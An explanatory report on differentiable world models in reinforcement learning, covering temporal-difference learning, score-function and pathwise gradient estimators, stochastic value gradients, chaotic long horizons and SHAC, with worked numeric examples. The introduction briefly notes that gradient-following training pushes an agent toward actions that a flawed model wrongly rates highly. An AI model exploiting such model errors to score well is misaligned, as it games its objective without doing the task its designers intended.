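# Differentiable world models in AI training and their limits for discrete agents

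## What a differentiable world model is

A world model, which can be learned from data or built by hand, predicts the next state of an agent's environment after an action, and often the reward. An agent is anything that acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that issues commands to a computer. If the prediction is a differentiable function of the action, the agent can use calculus to find the direction in which to change the action to increase the predicted reward, and learn from that. In model-free learning, the usual alternative, the agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that turned out well.

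Engineers developed the differentiable approach around 1990 on problems such as reversing a truck and balancing a pole, where an action is a quantity like a steering angle or a force. The approach is harder to apply to an agent that chooses words or tool calls, because these can't be changed by small amounts as a force can. It also matters for safety, because training that follows a model's gradient toward better predicted results will also push the agent toward actions that the model wrongly predicts will work well.

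### States, actions, rewards and values

A robot arm reaching for a cup can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The state is the situation at one moment, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. The action is what the controller sends next, in this case a torque for each motor. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from the current state. After every action the arm receives a reward, a number set by a rule the designer fixes in advance, for example 1 when the fingers close on the cup and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from rest to grasp or failure. A rollout is any sequence of steps, real or simulated, and its horizon is the number of steps in it.

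The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a grasp on the next action is worth 1, a grasp one step later 0.9, and a grasp two steps later 0.81. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. This is difficult because nearly all the movements that make a grasp possible earn no reward when the arm makes them, so the learning algorithm has to identify which ones contributed to a later reward.

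Model-free value learning handles this with a value function, or critic: a learned estimate of the return to be expected from a state, or from a state and an action. The standard way to learn one is temporal-difference learning. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (1989), describe it as making predictions at neighbouring time steps consistent with one another, and anchoring the chain wherever the environment supplies real information. Written out, with V for the value, α for the learning rate, γ for the discount factor, r for the reward and s′ for the state that follows s:

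V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For example, suppose the arm passes through three states (at rest, near the cup and touching it) and the action taken while touching ends in a grasp. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the values start at zero. On the first attempt, only the value of the last state changes. Its reward is 1 and its old value is 0, so its value moves halfway to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second attempt, the "near" state receives no reward but leads to a state whose value is now 0.5. Its target is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its value moves halfway there, to 0.225.

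| Successful attempts so far | At rest | Near the cup | Touching the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the cup travels back one state per attempt, so a movement of a hundred steps would need a hundred successful attempts before the estimate for the starting position changed at all. Common variants shorten the wait by passing a reward back over several steps at once. To choose between actions, the arm learns values for pairs of state and action by the same kind of update, and the policy shifts towards the actions with higher values. The method doesn't need a model of how torque moves a hand. This makes it slow but also very general, since it works equally well whether the actions are torques or buttons.

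### What a model of the world is for

A world model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that in reinforcement learning the term often means a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a second function that predicts the reward. Other researchers use the term more loosely for general-purpose simulators, and they disagree about whether large video generators qualify. This report uses the narrow meaning because it makes the action an input. When the agent cannot observe the full state, for instance because a hand hides a cup from the camera, the model must first infer a state from the history of observations and actions.

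Such a model can generate experience. Real attempts take time and wear out motors, so a designer can run the policy in the model instead and train an ordinary model-free learner on the simulated steps. *Learned world models*, a set of lecture slides by Vitay, describes Dyna-Q this way and contrasts it with planning, in which the agent searches over possible futures before it acts. To plan, the arm's controller would run several candidate sequences of torques through the model, compare the predicted returns, carry out the first action of the best sequence and then search again from wherever the hand ended up. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, also searches with a learned model.

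The remaining use is to supply gradients with respect to actions. The designer runs the policy through the model for some number of steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and differentiates the sum backwards through every prediction to every action. The result, called the pathwise gradient, is how much the return would change if each action, such as a torque, were slightly larger. An alternative, the score-function gradient, doesn't require differentiating the model.

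In practice the uses overlap. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) had one network propose a plan, then improved the plan by gradient descent through a chain of world models before running it. They applied this to a robotics task and to pole balancing. This is a search that uses gradients to adjust a single plan. Propagating the same derivatives one stage further, into the weights of a policy, changes how the agent behaves in every later situation.

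### Two derivatives of the same model

Nearly every modern world model is a neural network that is differentiable in its weights, because training uses those derivatives. Researchers may not also differentiate the model with respect to the agent's actions. The two derivatives have different uses, which a one-dimensional version of the arm illustrates.

Suppose the hand is 30 centimetres from the cup and the policy sends a motor command of 10 units. The model predicts the next distance as d′ = d − k·a, where d is the present distance, a is the command and k is the model's only weight, currently 0.8. The prediction is 30 − 8 = 22 centimetres, but the hand ends up at 21. Training differentiates the squared prediction error with respect to k, treating the action as fixed data. The derivative is 2 × (22 − 21) × (−10) = −20, so a larger k would reduce the error, and repeated small corrections bring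 k to 0.9.

To train the policy, we hold k fixed and differentiate the reward with respect to the command a. A reward of 1 for a grasp and 0 otherwise would be useless here, because a hand that moves a centimetre closer without touching the cup still gets 0, so the derivative is zero. If the reward is minus the distance instead, its derivative with respect to a is k, or 0.9, because one more unit of command brings the hand 0.9 centimetres closer. If the policy is a = w·d, with w at one third and d at 30, the chain rule multiplies 0.9 by 30 to give 27 as the derivative of the reward with respect to the policy's weight w. This gives the direction in which to change w after a single step in the model, without a critic having to propagate reward information back over many attempts.

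*Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni et al., 2024) sets out the full procedure, with the two derivatives on separate lines. The agent collects an episode with its current policy and stores it. An inner loop then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error on stored episodes. A second inner loop rolls the policy out inside the model, computes the predicted return, differentiates it with respect to the policy's weights and takes a gradient step to increase it. The cycle then repeats with a new episode.

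Many successful systems use gradients only to fit the world model. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a recurrent neural network to imitate popular reinforcement-learning environments. In one experiment, they trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, then transferred its policy to the original environment. They found the policy by evolution, which tries variants and keeps the better ones, so the search used none of the world model's derivatives even though the model was differentiable. Similarly, a language model that learns to predict what a computer terminal will print is routinely fitted by gradient descent, but this doesn't establish whether a derivative with respect to the typed command would mean anything.

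Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives either. Jordan and Jacobs noticed this problem in their own design. Because the policy computes the action from the state, the action adds no information beyond the state, and the model can predict well with arbitrary weights on the action. In the arm example, if the policy always sends one third of the distance, then d′ = d − 0.9a, d′ = 0.7d and d′ = 0.3d + 1.2a all fit the data perfectly, and all three predict 21 centimetres from 30. Yet in the second equation the command has no effect, and in the third a stronger command pushes the hand away from the cup. These differences do not matter to an agent that uses the model only to predict what its present policy would do, but an agent that follows the derivative may learn to do the opposite of what works. Jordan and Jacobs reported that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing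 derivatives through a network, tends to find meaningful weights for the action anyway. They encouraged this by using a learning rate of 0.9 on the connections from the action and 0.3 on those from the state. Randomly varying the actions addresses the problem more directly, because the state then no longer fully determines the action in the data.

### Learned models and hand-written simulators

Engineers can program a differentiable world model directly or train one on data. If they know the equations of motion, they can write them in software that supports automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. They can then obtain the gradient of the return from the simulator. When the dynamics are unknown, according to Ma and colleagues, the designer instead trains a model on data from the environment and differentiates through its predictions.

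Simulators and learned models go wrong in different ways. In a simulator, the effect of a torque on the hand follows from mechanics, so no quirk in the data can reverse its sign, but a wrong friction coefficient or a missing cable makes both the predictions and the derivatives wrong. A learned model can capture the effects of the friction and the cable without anyone having to describe them, but it is reliable only near the situations and actions in its data. Many simulators also compute the next state without providing derivatives, so the designer has to train a differentiable imitation of the simulator, just as for the real arm.

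### Origins, 1989 to 1992

*Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), by Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow at Stanford, describes a differentiable world model used to train the "truck backer-upper", a simulated trailer truck that had to reverse to a loading dock without ever pulling forward. Nguyen and Widrow first backed the truck up at random and trained a network, the emulator, to predict its next position from its present position and the steering signal. A second network, the controller, then steered until the truck hit something. The only error available was the final one, based on how far the back of the trailer was from the dock and how far it was from parallel. The controller needed an error for each steering decision, but errors could not be backpropagated through the truck itself. Nguyen and Widrow instead backpropagated the final error through the emulator and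 controller in alternation, back to the first move. Each network had two layers, so a full run was equivalent to a network with four layers for every step of the manoeuvre.

Training took about 20,000 backups in 16 lessons. The lessons began with the trailer half a truck length from the dock and pointing at it, then moved on to greater distances and worse angles. Near the end of training, the trailer's typical sideways error was about 3 percent of a truck length and its angle was off by about 7 degrees. The controller also worked from starting positions not used in training. Penalizing steering effort in the objective gave paths with fewer sharp turns but a somewhat larger final error.

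Nguyen and Widrow measured the final error on the actual truck kinematics and used the emulator only to propagate that error back to the controller, a separation that later work has largely dropped. A controller therefore could not score well by reaching a position that the emulator wrongly predicted to be the dock. In Ma and colleagues' procedure, the model supplies both the predicted return and its derivatives, so an error in the model can distort both the estimate of the policy's performance and the updates meant to improve it.

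Ma and colleagues trace the idea to work by Paul Werbos in 1974. Jürgen Schmidhuber took it up in a 1990 technical report, *Making the World Differentiable*. Zidan and colleagues credit him with an early formulation of the world model as a separate module, attached to a controller and trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. His version used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to handle environments where the current observation alone does not determine the best action.

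Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart arrived at the same method by studying how a learner uses a teacher's guidance. A teacher can show a learner where its hand should be, but not which torques will move it there. The teacher's targets are "distal" because they specify outcomes, while the learner directly controls only "proximal" quantities such as torques. In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991), Jordan and Rumelhart showed that ordinary supervised learning still works when an unknown dynamical system lies between actions and desired outcomes, provided that the learner has an internal model of that system. Their 1992 journal article introduced the method's lasting name, supervised learning with a distal teacher. As in the truck example, the error came from the real outcome, and the model supplied only the derivative of the outcome with respect to the action.

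Jordan and Jacobs had by then extended the method to outcomes remote in time. Their controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. A network learned by temporal differences to predict the inverse of the time left until failure from the current state and action. They then used the derivative of that prediction with respect to the action to train the controller. The network did not predict the next state, so today it would be called a critic rather than a world model. This shows that gradients with respect to actions can also come from a value function. The controller learned to balance the pole in eighteen of twenty runs and got stuck in local minima in the other two. Earlier work on the same problem had let the controller choose between only two forces, whereas Jordan and Jacobs let it apply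 a force of any real value.

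## Two ways to estimate how an action changes the return

The robot arm's policy in the earlier example always sent the same command from the same distance. Most modern policies include some randomness, because an agent that never varies its actions can't discover better ones. Such a policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, for instance a normal distribution whose mean a neural network computes from the state. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to raise the average reward, so it needs the gradient of that average:

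∇θ E[ r(a) ], with a sampled from p(a; θ)

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, p(a; θ) is the probability (or probability density) of that action, E is the average over sampled actions, and ∇θ is the derivative with respect to the weights θ. Computing the average exactly would usually require trying every possible action, so algorithms estimate the gradient from samples.

An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average to the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter. Unbiased estimates make it possible to guarantee that the optimiser converges, while low variance lets it take larger steps and so finish sooner (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*). Of the two main estimators, the score-function gradient differentiates the probability of the action, and the pathwise gradient differentiates the reward.

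### The score-function gradient

The average reward is the integral of p(a; θ) r(a) over all actions. The weights affect only the probabilities, so differentiating gives

∇θ E[ r(a) ] = ∫ r(a) ∇θ p(a; θ) da

An agent can't estimate this by simply acting, because ∇θ p is not a probability. It is negative for actions that become less likely. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gets around this. Since ∇θ log p equals ∇θ p divided by p, substituting p ∇θ log p for ∇θ p turns the integral back into an average over the policy's own actions:

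∇θ E[ r(a) ] = E[ r(a) ∇θ log p(a; θ) ]

The agent samples an action, observes the reward and multiplies it by the score, ∇θ log p. The estimate uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a formula, a closed-source simulator or a person pressing a button.

The same trick works for a whole episode. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out when we differentiate because they don't contain θ. With R for the return and π for the policy, this leaves

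∇θ E[ R ] = E[ R × Σ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The learner therefore needs to know its own action probabilities and the return, but not the dynamics. According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups independently derived the estimator in the 1960s, one of them while designing stable nuclear reactors, and Ronald Williams developed it for reinforcement learning in 1992 as REINFORCE.

The score-function estimator is unbiased if the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and changing the weights doesn't change which actions are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give an example that breaks the second condition, in which the policy picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ and the reward is that number. The average reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ and the average estimate is −1/2, which has the wrong sign. The estimator accounts for existing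 actions becoming less likely as θ grows, but not for the new and better actions that become possible. Normal distributions don't have this problem because they give every action a nonzero density, whatever the weights. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimator also works for a choice from a fixed list, and that its main drawback is high variance.

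### The pathwise gradient

The pathwise gradient starts by separating the randomness from the weights. Instead of sampling an action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program samples ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computes a = μ + σε. The actions have the same distribution as before, but each one is now a differentiable function of μ and σ. Machine-learning researchers call this the reparameterisation trick. Because the distribution of ε doesn't depend on θ, the derivative can move inside the average:

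∇θ E[ r(a) ] = E[ r′(a) ∇θ a ]

Raising μ by a small amount raises the action by the same amount, so the gradient estimate for μ is the slope of the reward at the sampled action.

In an episode, an action also affects later rewards through the states that follow. If the dynamics are s′ = f(s, a), the effect of the weights on the next state is

ds′/dθ = (∂f/∂s)(ds/dθ) + (∂f/∂a)(da/dθ)

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier actions, and the second adds the effect of the latest one. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (Deng, 2026) applies this recursion to simulators with known, deterministic dynamics. Automatic differentiation computes it in reverse, from the rewards back to the weights. The same method can handle random dynamics if the program can express the environment's noise as another input to f.

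This method needs actions that can change by small amounts and usable derivatives of both the dynamics and the reward, not just action probabilities. The estimate is then unbiased if the return is continuous, but it can be badly wrong where the return jumps. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, add that "unbiased" here refers to the objective inside the simulation. A pathwise gradient through a wrong model can be an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity.

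### A worked example

Suppose the policy samples its action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and the reward is −(a − 3)², so the best action is 3. The average reward is −(μ − 3)² − 1. Its derivative with respect to μ is 6 at μ = 0, so both estimators should average 6 there.

The pathwise gradient estimate is the slope of the reward at the action ε, which is −2(ε − 3) = 6 − 2ε. Since ε has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate has mean 6 and variance 2² × 1 = 4.

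The score-function gradient estimate multiplies the reward by the score, which for a normal distribution with variance 1 is a − μ, or ε here. The product is −ε(ε − 3)², which is negative for every positive ε except 3. An action of 1 has a reward of −4, better than the mean action's −9, yet the estimate from that sample moves the policy away from it. This happens because almost every reward is negative, so the updates make almost every sampled action less likely. The policy improves only because the updates suppress bad actions more strongly than good ones.

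The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This doesn't bias the estimate, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the average score is therefore zero. Onoda and colleagues use the objective at the mean of the distribution as their baseline, and the equivalent here is the reward at the mean action, −9. The estimate becomes

ε × [ −(ε − 3)² + 9 ] = 6ε² − ε³

The averages of ε², ε⁴ and ε⁶ for a standard normal variable are 1, 3 and 15, and odd powers average zero. The mean of the estimate is therefore 6 × 1 = 6. The square of the estimate is 36ε⁴ − 12ε⁵ + ε⁶, which averages 36 × 3 + 15 = 123. Subtracting the squared mean, 36, leaves a variance of 87.

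| Sampled action | Reward | Pathwise estimate | Score-function estimate, no baseline | Score-function estimate, baseline −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −25 | 10 | 50 | 32 |
| −1 | −16 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 0 | −9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 16 |

Without the baseline the variance is 222, so the baseline removes more than half of it. The best constant, −12, reduces the variance only a little further, to 78. The remaining variance comes from the method itself, because an action close to the mean gives an estimate close to zero whatever its reward, and an action far from the mean gives a very large one. The pathwise estimate from the action 0 is exact because the program can compute the slope there directly.

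Now suppose the agent controls ten joints, each with its own independent action of the same kind, and the reward is the sum of the ten separate rewards. The slope with respect to the first joint's action doesn't involve the other nine, so the pathwise variance for that joint stays at 4. The score-function estimate multiplies the first joint's noise by the total reward, which includes what the other joints happened to do. With the reward at the mean action, now −90, as the baseline, it is

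ε₁ × [ (6ε₁ − ε₁²) + S ]

where S is the sum of 6εⱼ − εⱼ² over the other nine joints. Each of those terms has mean −1 and variance 38, so S has mean −9, variance 342 and an average square of 342 + 81 = 423. The average square of the whole estimate has three parts: 123 from the first joint alone, 423 from S, and 54 from the cross term, which is 2 × (−3) × (−9) because ε₁²(6ε₁ − ε₁²) averages −3. They add up to 600, and subtracting 36 leaves a variance of 564. Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N, so the score-function method needs 141 samples to match the precision of one pathwise sample. With a single joint it needs about 22.

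Part of this growth comes from the baseline. The average total reward is −100 rather than −90, and using −100 as the baseline lowers the variance to 424. Each extra joint then adds 38 to the variance. For this reason, many practical algorithms use a learned value function, called the critic, as the baseline and weight the score by how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted for that state. But the noise from the other joints remains, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the actions can't account for what each joint did.

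The pathwise gradient can have higher variance than the score-function gradient, because its variance depends on how steep the reward is, while the score-function variance depends on how large the reward is. If the reward in the one-joint example were cos(5a), its value would stay between −1 and 1, but its slope would range from −5 to 5. The pathwise variance would be 12.5 and the score-function variance 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared the estimators on increasingly sharp cosine and exponential functions. They point out that machine-learning systems often learn the function they differentiate, so the better estimator can change during training. Long rollouts can also make the return extremely steep with respect to the early actions.

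An algorithm can also compute both estimates and average them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. In the one-joint example, the pathwise estimate would get about 96 percent of the weight, and the variance would fall from 4 to 3.8 if the two estimates used independent samples. Mixing is more useful when neither estimator is clearly better.

### Model-free methods with pathwise gradients

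Model-free methods can use either the score-function gradient or the pathwise gradient, although the pathwise gradient is commonly associated with world models. REINFORCE uses the score-function gradient, as does Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free method that also adjusts action probabilities according to sampled outcomes. Another large family of model-free methods uses the pathwise gradient by differentiating a critic Q(s, a), also called an action-value function.

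The theory for deterministic policies comes from Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, whose algorithms outperformed their stochastic counterparts on several benchmarks, particularly when the action had many dimensions. A deterministic policy has no action probabilities to differentiate. Silver and colleagues showed that its policy gradient is instead the average gradient of the action-value function:

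∇θ J = E[ ∇a Q(s, a) × ∇θ π(s; θ) ], evaluated at a = π(s; θ)

Here J is the expected return. The formula is an application of the chain rule. ∇a Q measures how the return changes with the action, and ∇θ π measures how the action changes with the weights. Since a deterministic policy doesn't explore, a separate, noisier policy can collect the data.

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) applies this result to deep networks in an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which it describes as model-free. DDPG trains its critic by temporal-difference learning and its policy by the formula above (*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, 2025), and no part of it predicts the next state. Jordan and Jacobs used the same principle to train their pole-balancing controller in 1989.

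Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another popular model-free method, does the same with a random policy. In its usual continuous-action form, it computes the action from the state and a noise sample, then differentiates the critic at that action, together with a bonus for keeping the policy random. SAC's gradient comes from the slope of its critic, although Deng groups SAC with methods that estimate the policy gradient from sampled returns. Deng is right that SAC can't exploit the derivatives of the dynamics.

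Conversely, an agent that trains on rollouts from a world model can use the score-function gradient. The choice of estimator is therefore separate from the choice to use a world model.

### How many steps to differentiate

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, placed these methods on a single scale. Their starting point is the relation between neighbouring values that temporal-difference learning relies on, with the next state written as f(s, a):

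V(s) = r(s, a) + γ V(f(s, a))

An algorithm can differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the action, using a learned value function for the second term. It can also expand that term into another reward and another state, and so on to the end of the episode. Or it can learn the whole right-hand side as one function, Q(s, a), and differentiate that. Heess and colleagues call these algorithms stochastic value gradients, or SVG, and number them by how many steps of dynamics they differentiate. SVG(0) differentiates only an action-value function, SVG(1) differentiates one step of a learned model and then a state-value function, and SVG(∞) differentiates the model through the whole episode and needs no value function. SVG(0) is the counterpart of DDPG for stochastic policies.

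If every learned component is exact, all three give the same answer. Suppose the arm's hand is 10 centimetres from the cup and two commands remain. Each command *a* shortens the distance by *a* centimetres, the policy always sends half the remaining distance, and the reward after each command is minus the squared distance. The hand moves from 10 to 5 to 2.5 centimetres away. Without discounting, all three give 12.5 as the derivative of the return with respect to the first command.

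| Method | Calculation | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| SVG(0) | Q(d, a) = −1.25(d − a)², with slope 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 | Action-value function |
| SVG(1) | 10 from the first reward, plus 2.5 from the slope of V(d) = −0.25d² at 5 centimetres | One-step model and state-value function |
| SVG(∞) | 10 from the first reward, plus 2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from the second | Model, differentiated at every step |

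The last row has a factor of 0.5 because the policy reacts. If the first command brings the hand one centimetre closer, the second command is half a centimetre smaller, so only half the gain remains at the end.

In practice the components are not exact, and their errors have different effects. SVG(0) depends on the slope of Q with respect to the action. Temporal-difference learning fits the value of Q and, as with a world model, a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate slope. In the one-joint example, a critic that learned −(a − 3)² + 0.1 sin(50a) would never be wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope at 0 would be 11 instead of 6, and at 0.063 it would be about 0.9. Q also combines the dynamics, the reward and the policy's later behaviour in one function, so the critic must be partly relearned whenever the policy improves.

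SVG(∞) avoids this because the dynamics don't depend on the policy, so old experience remains valid for training the model. But it needs accurate derivatives of the next state with respect to both the state and the action at every step. The backward pass multiplies these derivatives together, so their errors can compound. SVG(∞) also makes only one policy update after each episode and doesn't reuse that episode's data for later ones, whereas SVG(1) can reuse stored transitions.

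SVG(1) requires less of each component. The model only has to be accurate for one step, and the value function needs the right slope with respect to the state but doesn't need to represent the action. Heess and colleagues concluded that the choice between SVG(0) and SVG(1) depends on whether the value function or the model is easier to learn for the task. They expected models to be most useful when an agent faces several tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards.

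Their experiments support this account of the errors. They trained a simulated swimmer, a chain of three links in a fluid, using networks with 20, 10 and then 5 hidden units to model each state dimension. SVG(∞) performed much worse as the networks shrank, while SVG(1) was unaffected. On a cart-pole task they instead reduced the first layer of the value function from 200 hidden units to 100 and then 50. SVG(1) lost less performance than a deterministic policy gradient method that relied on Q, presumably because the dynamics model supplied some of the information that the smaller value function could not represent.

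They also compared SVG(1) with a model-free actor-critic method that used the same code to learn its value function but updated the policy with a score-function gradient. SVG(1) did better, most clearly on swimmers with more links. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the estimator, because SVG(1) also learned from a dynamics model.

Heess and colleagues reduced the effect of model errors in another way, by differentiating along real trajectories. After each real step, the algorithm infers the noise that would have made the model produce the observed next state, then takes the model's derivatives at the real states. As in Nguyen and Widrow's truck, the model supplies derivatives while the real system determines where the agent ends up. They tested this on a simulated hand that had to pull a ball on a spring to a target, with random forces acting on the ball and a reward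 only at the end of 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily. An otherwise identical algorithm that differentiated through model-generated rollouts made little progress because prediction errors accumulated over the 1,000 steps.

Intermediate versions are also possible. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) describes SVG(N), which unrolls a learned model for N steps and then uses an action-value function. This allowed a direct comparison between SVG(0) and SVG(1).

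The same choice arises even when the dynamics are exact. Deng divides long simulated episodes into segments, differentiates within each segment, and accounts for later rewards with either a critic or the rewards the agent actually collected. The program treats the collected rewards as constants, so they contribute nothing to the gradient and each action gets credit only for rewards within its own segment. This version still performed better with short segments, where the version with a critic collapsed. A critic can extend the gradient past the end of a segment, but only if its slope is accurate, and the policy depends more on that slope when segments are shorter.

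## Long horizons and sudden changes: two failures of the pathwise gradient

The pathwise gradient can fail even when the model it differentiates is exact. Over a long rollout, the derivative of a late reward with respect to an early action can become enormous or shrink to almost zero. When an outcome changes abruptly, as when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, the derivative can be zero at every sampled action even though the choice of action greatly affects the outcome.

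### Products of Jacobians

The backward pass multiplies together one derivative for every step between an action and a later reward. With J for the derivative of one state with respect to the previous state, the effect of the action at step t on the state k steps later is

∂sₜ₊ₖ/∂aₜ = Jₜ₊ₖ₋₁ × … × Jₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂aₜ

When the state has several components, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, each J is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how every component of the new state responds to every component of the old one. With a single component it is just a number, the gain of the step. A gain above 1 means that small differences grow, as when a pole tips further from the vertical. A gain below 1 means that they fade, as when friction slows a moving hand. If the gain is the same at every step, the product is a power of it:

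| Steps | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.028 | 1 | 18 |
| 32 | 0.0008 | 1 | 342 |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 1 | 83 million |

With a gain of 1.2 per step, the most distant rewards dominate the gradient, and a learned model usually predicts those rewards worst. Designers often cap the gradient's length, but the distant rewards still determine its direction. With a gain of 0.8, a reward 32 steps away has almost no influence on the update, even if it is the only reward in the episode. Errors in the derivatives compound in the same way. If the true gain is 1 and the learned model's gain is 1.05, the model overstates an action's effect 100 steps later by a factor of about 130.

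A system is chaotic if small differences keep growing like this on average. The return usually still stays within fixed limits, so it must rise and fall very rapidly as the action changes. Suppose the return is cos(ka) and k grows by a factor of 1.2 with every step, reaching 342 after 32 steps. If the policy samples its action from a standard normal distribution, the pathwise estimate has a variance of about 58,000, while the score-function estimate has a variance of 0.5, the same as for cos(5a) in the previous section. The true gradient is practically zero because the noise in the action spans many peaks and troughs and averages them out.

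In 2018, Parmas and colleagues drew attention to the problem in a paper whose title refers to "the curse of chaos". According to Onoda and colleagues, Parmas's group showed that chaotic dynamics can make the variance of the gradient explode as the horizon grows, and recommended combining the two estimators, weighted by inverse variance. Metz and colleagues added in 2021 that the derivatives of individual steps can be small while their product is still very large.

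Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, measured the effect on a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. As they lengthened the rollout, the variance of the pathwise gradient overtook that of the score-function gradient. They also proved an upper bound on the score-function variance that grows with the number of steps, the number of dimensions and the square of the largest possible return, but doesn't include the derivatives of the dynamics.

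Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, looked like a possible solution because their attention mechanism connects each output directly to every earlier input, so gradients don't have to pass through a long chain of intermediate steps. Ma and colleagues showed in 2024 that using a transformer as a world model doesn't shorten the chain if it predicts the next state from the history of states and actions, because each predicted state in a rollout becomes an input to the next prediction. The gradient flows through the direct connections, but it also flows through every predicted state in turn, along a path as long as in any other model. Ma and colleagues proved that the policy gradient can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the transformer's own derivatives are bounded.

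Ma and colleagues stopped feeding the predicted states back into the model. Their actions world model predicts the state at any later time using only the initial state and the actions taken since. The gradient from a reward to an action then passes through the network only once. If the model is built from a layer of self-attention, the upper bound on the gradient's size grows with the cube of the horizon instead of exponentially. A recurrent network doesn't gain this advantage because the gradient must still pass through its internal chain of steps. Ma and colleagues proved that differentiating through an ordinary step-by-step model is equivalent to using an actions world model whose recurrent cell is the dynamics.

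They tested this on a double pendulum whose starting position the agent had to choose so that it would end up in a given configuration. The true gradient and that of the history-based transformer both grew exponentially with the length of the episode. The transformer that saw only actions gave stable gradients and a smooth approximation of the return, and it produced better policies than the other models. On eight further control problems, it was the only model that worked reliably beyond 100 steps. These problems had few dimensions, however, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. Limiting the size of a gradient also doesn't guarantee that it points the right way. Its direction depends on how well the network has learned the effect of a whole sequence of actions, which is harder to learn than the effect of one.

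### Short rollouts with a value function at the end

A more common remedy is to stop the rollout before the product gets out of hand and let a value function estimate the rest of the return. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, built the best-known version, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC). It uses a hand-written differentiable simulator, so its derivatives don't suffer from errors in a learned model. For each rollout of h steps, the policy maximises

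[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₕ) ] / h

averaged over many rollouts that run in parallel. On Heess and colleagues' scale, SHAC lies between SVG(1) and SVG(∞), since the gradient flows through the steps inside the window and then through V at the last state.

In each training cycle, the program simulates 64 robots for 32 steps each, starting from where the previous cycle ended. It differentiates the objective through the simulator and updates the policy by one gradient step. No gradient passes back into the previous cycle. The program then uses the rewards from the same rollouts to calculate new target values for the states the robots visited, and fits the critic to them. The targets combine estimates that look ahead by different numbers of steps. To stabilise training, the policy's objective uses a slowly changing copy of the critic instead of the latest version.

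To illustrate the problem this solves, Xu and colleagues took a trained policy for a simulated humanoid, changed a single weight by small amounts and plotted how the objective over 1,000 steps varied. The curve had many local optima and sudden jumps, partly because the simulation ends early when the humanoid falls. The gradient computed by backpropagation had a length of more than a million. SHAC's objective, which uses 32 steps and a critic, gave a smooth curve.

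In tests on several simulated robots, SHAC needed fewer simulated steps than PPO or SAC, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the robot's body. All three methods ran on the same hardware and were tuned separately for each task. The hardest task was to make the lower half of a humanoid run by controlling 152 muscles.

| On the 152-muscle humanoid | Compared with PPO | Compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|
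| Reduction in simulated steps | 382 times | 170 times |
| Reduction in training time | over 17 times | over 30 times |

SHAC reached PPO's final reward in about 35 minutes and 1.7 million steps. After an hour and a half, its reward was twice the best that either model-free method had achieved. This fits the earlier calculation for ten joints, where each additional action added noise to the score-function estimate but not to the pathwise one.

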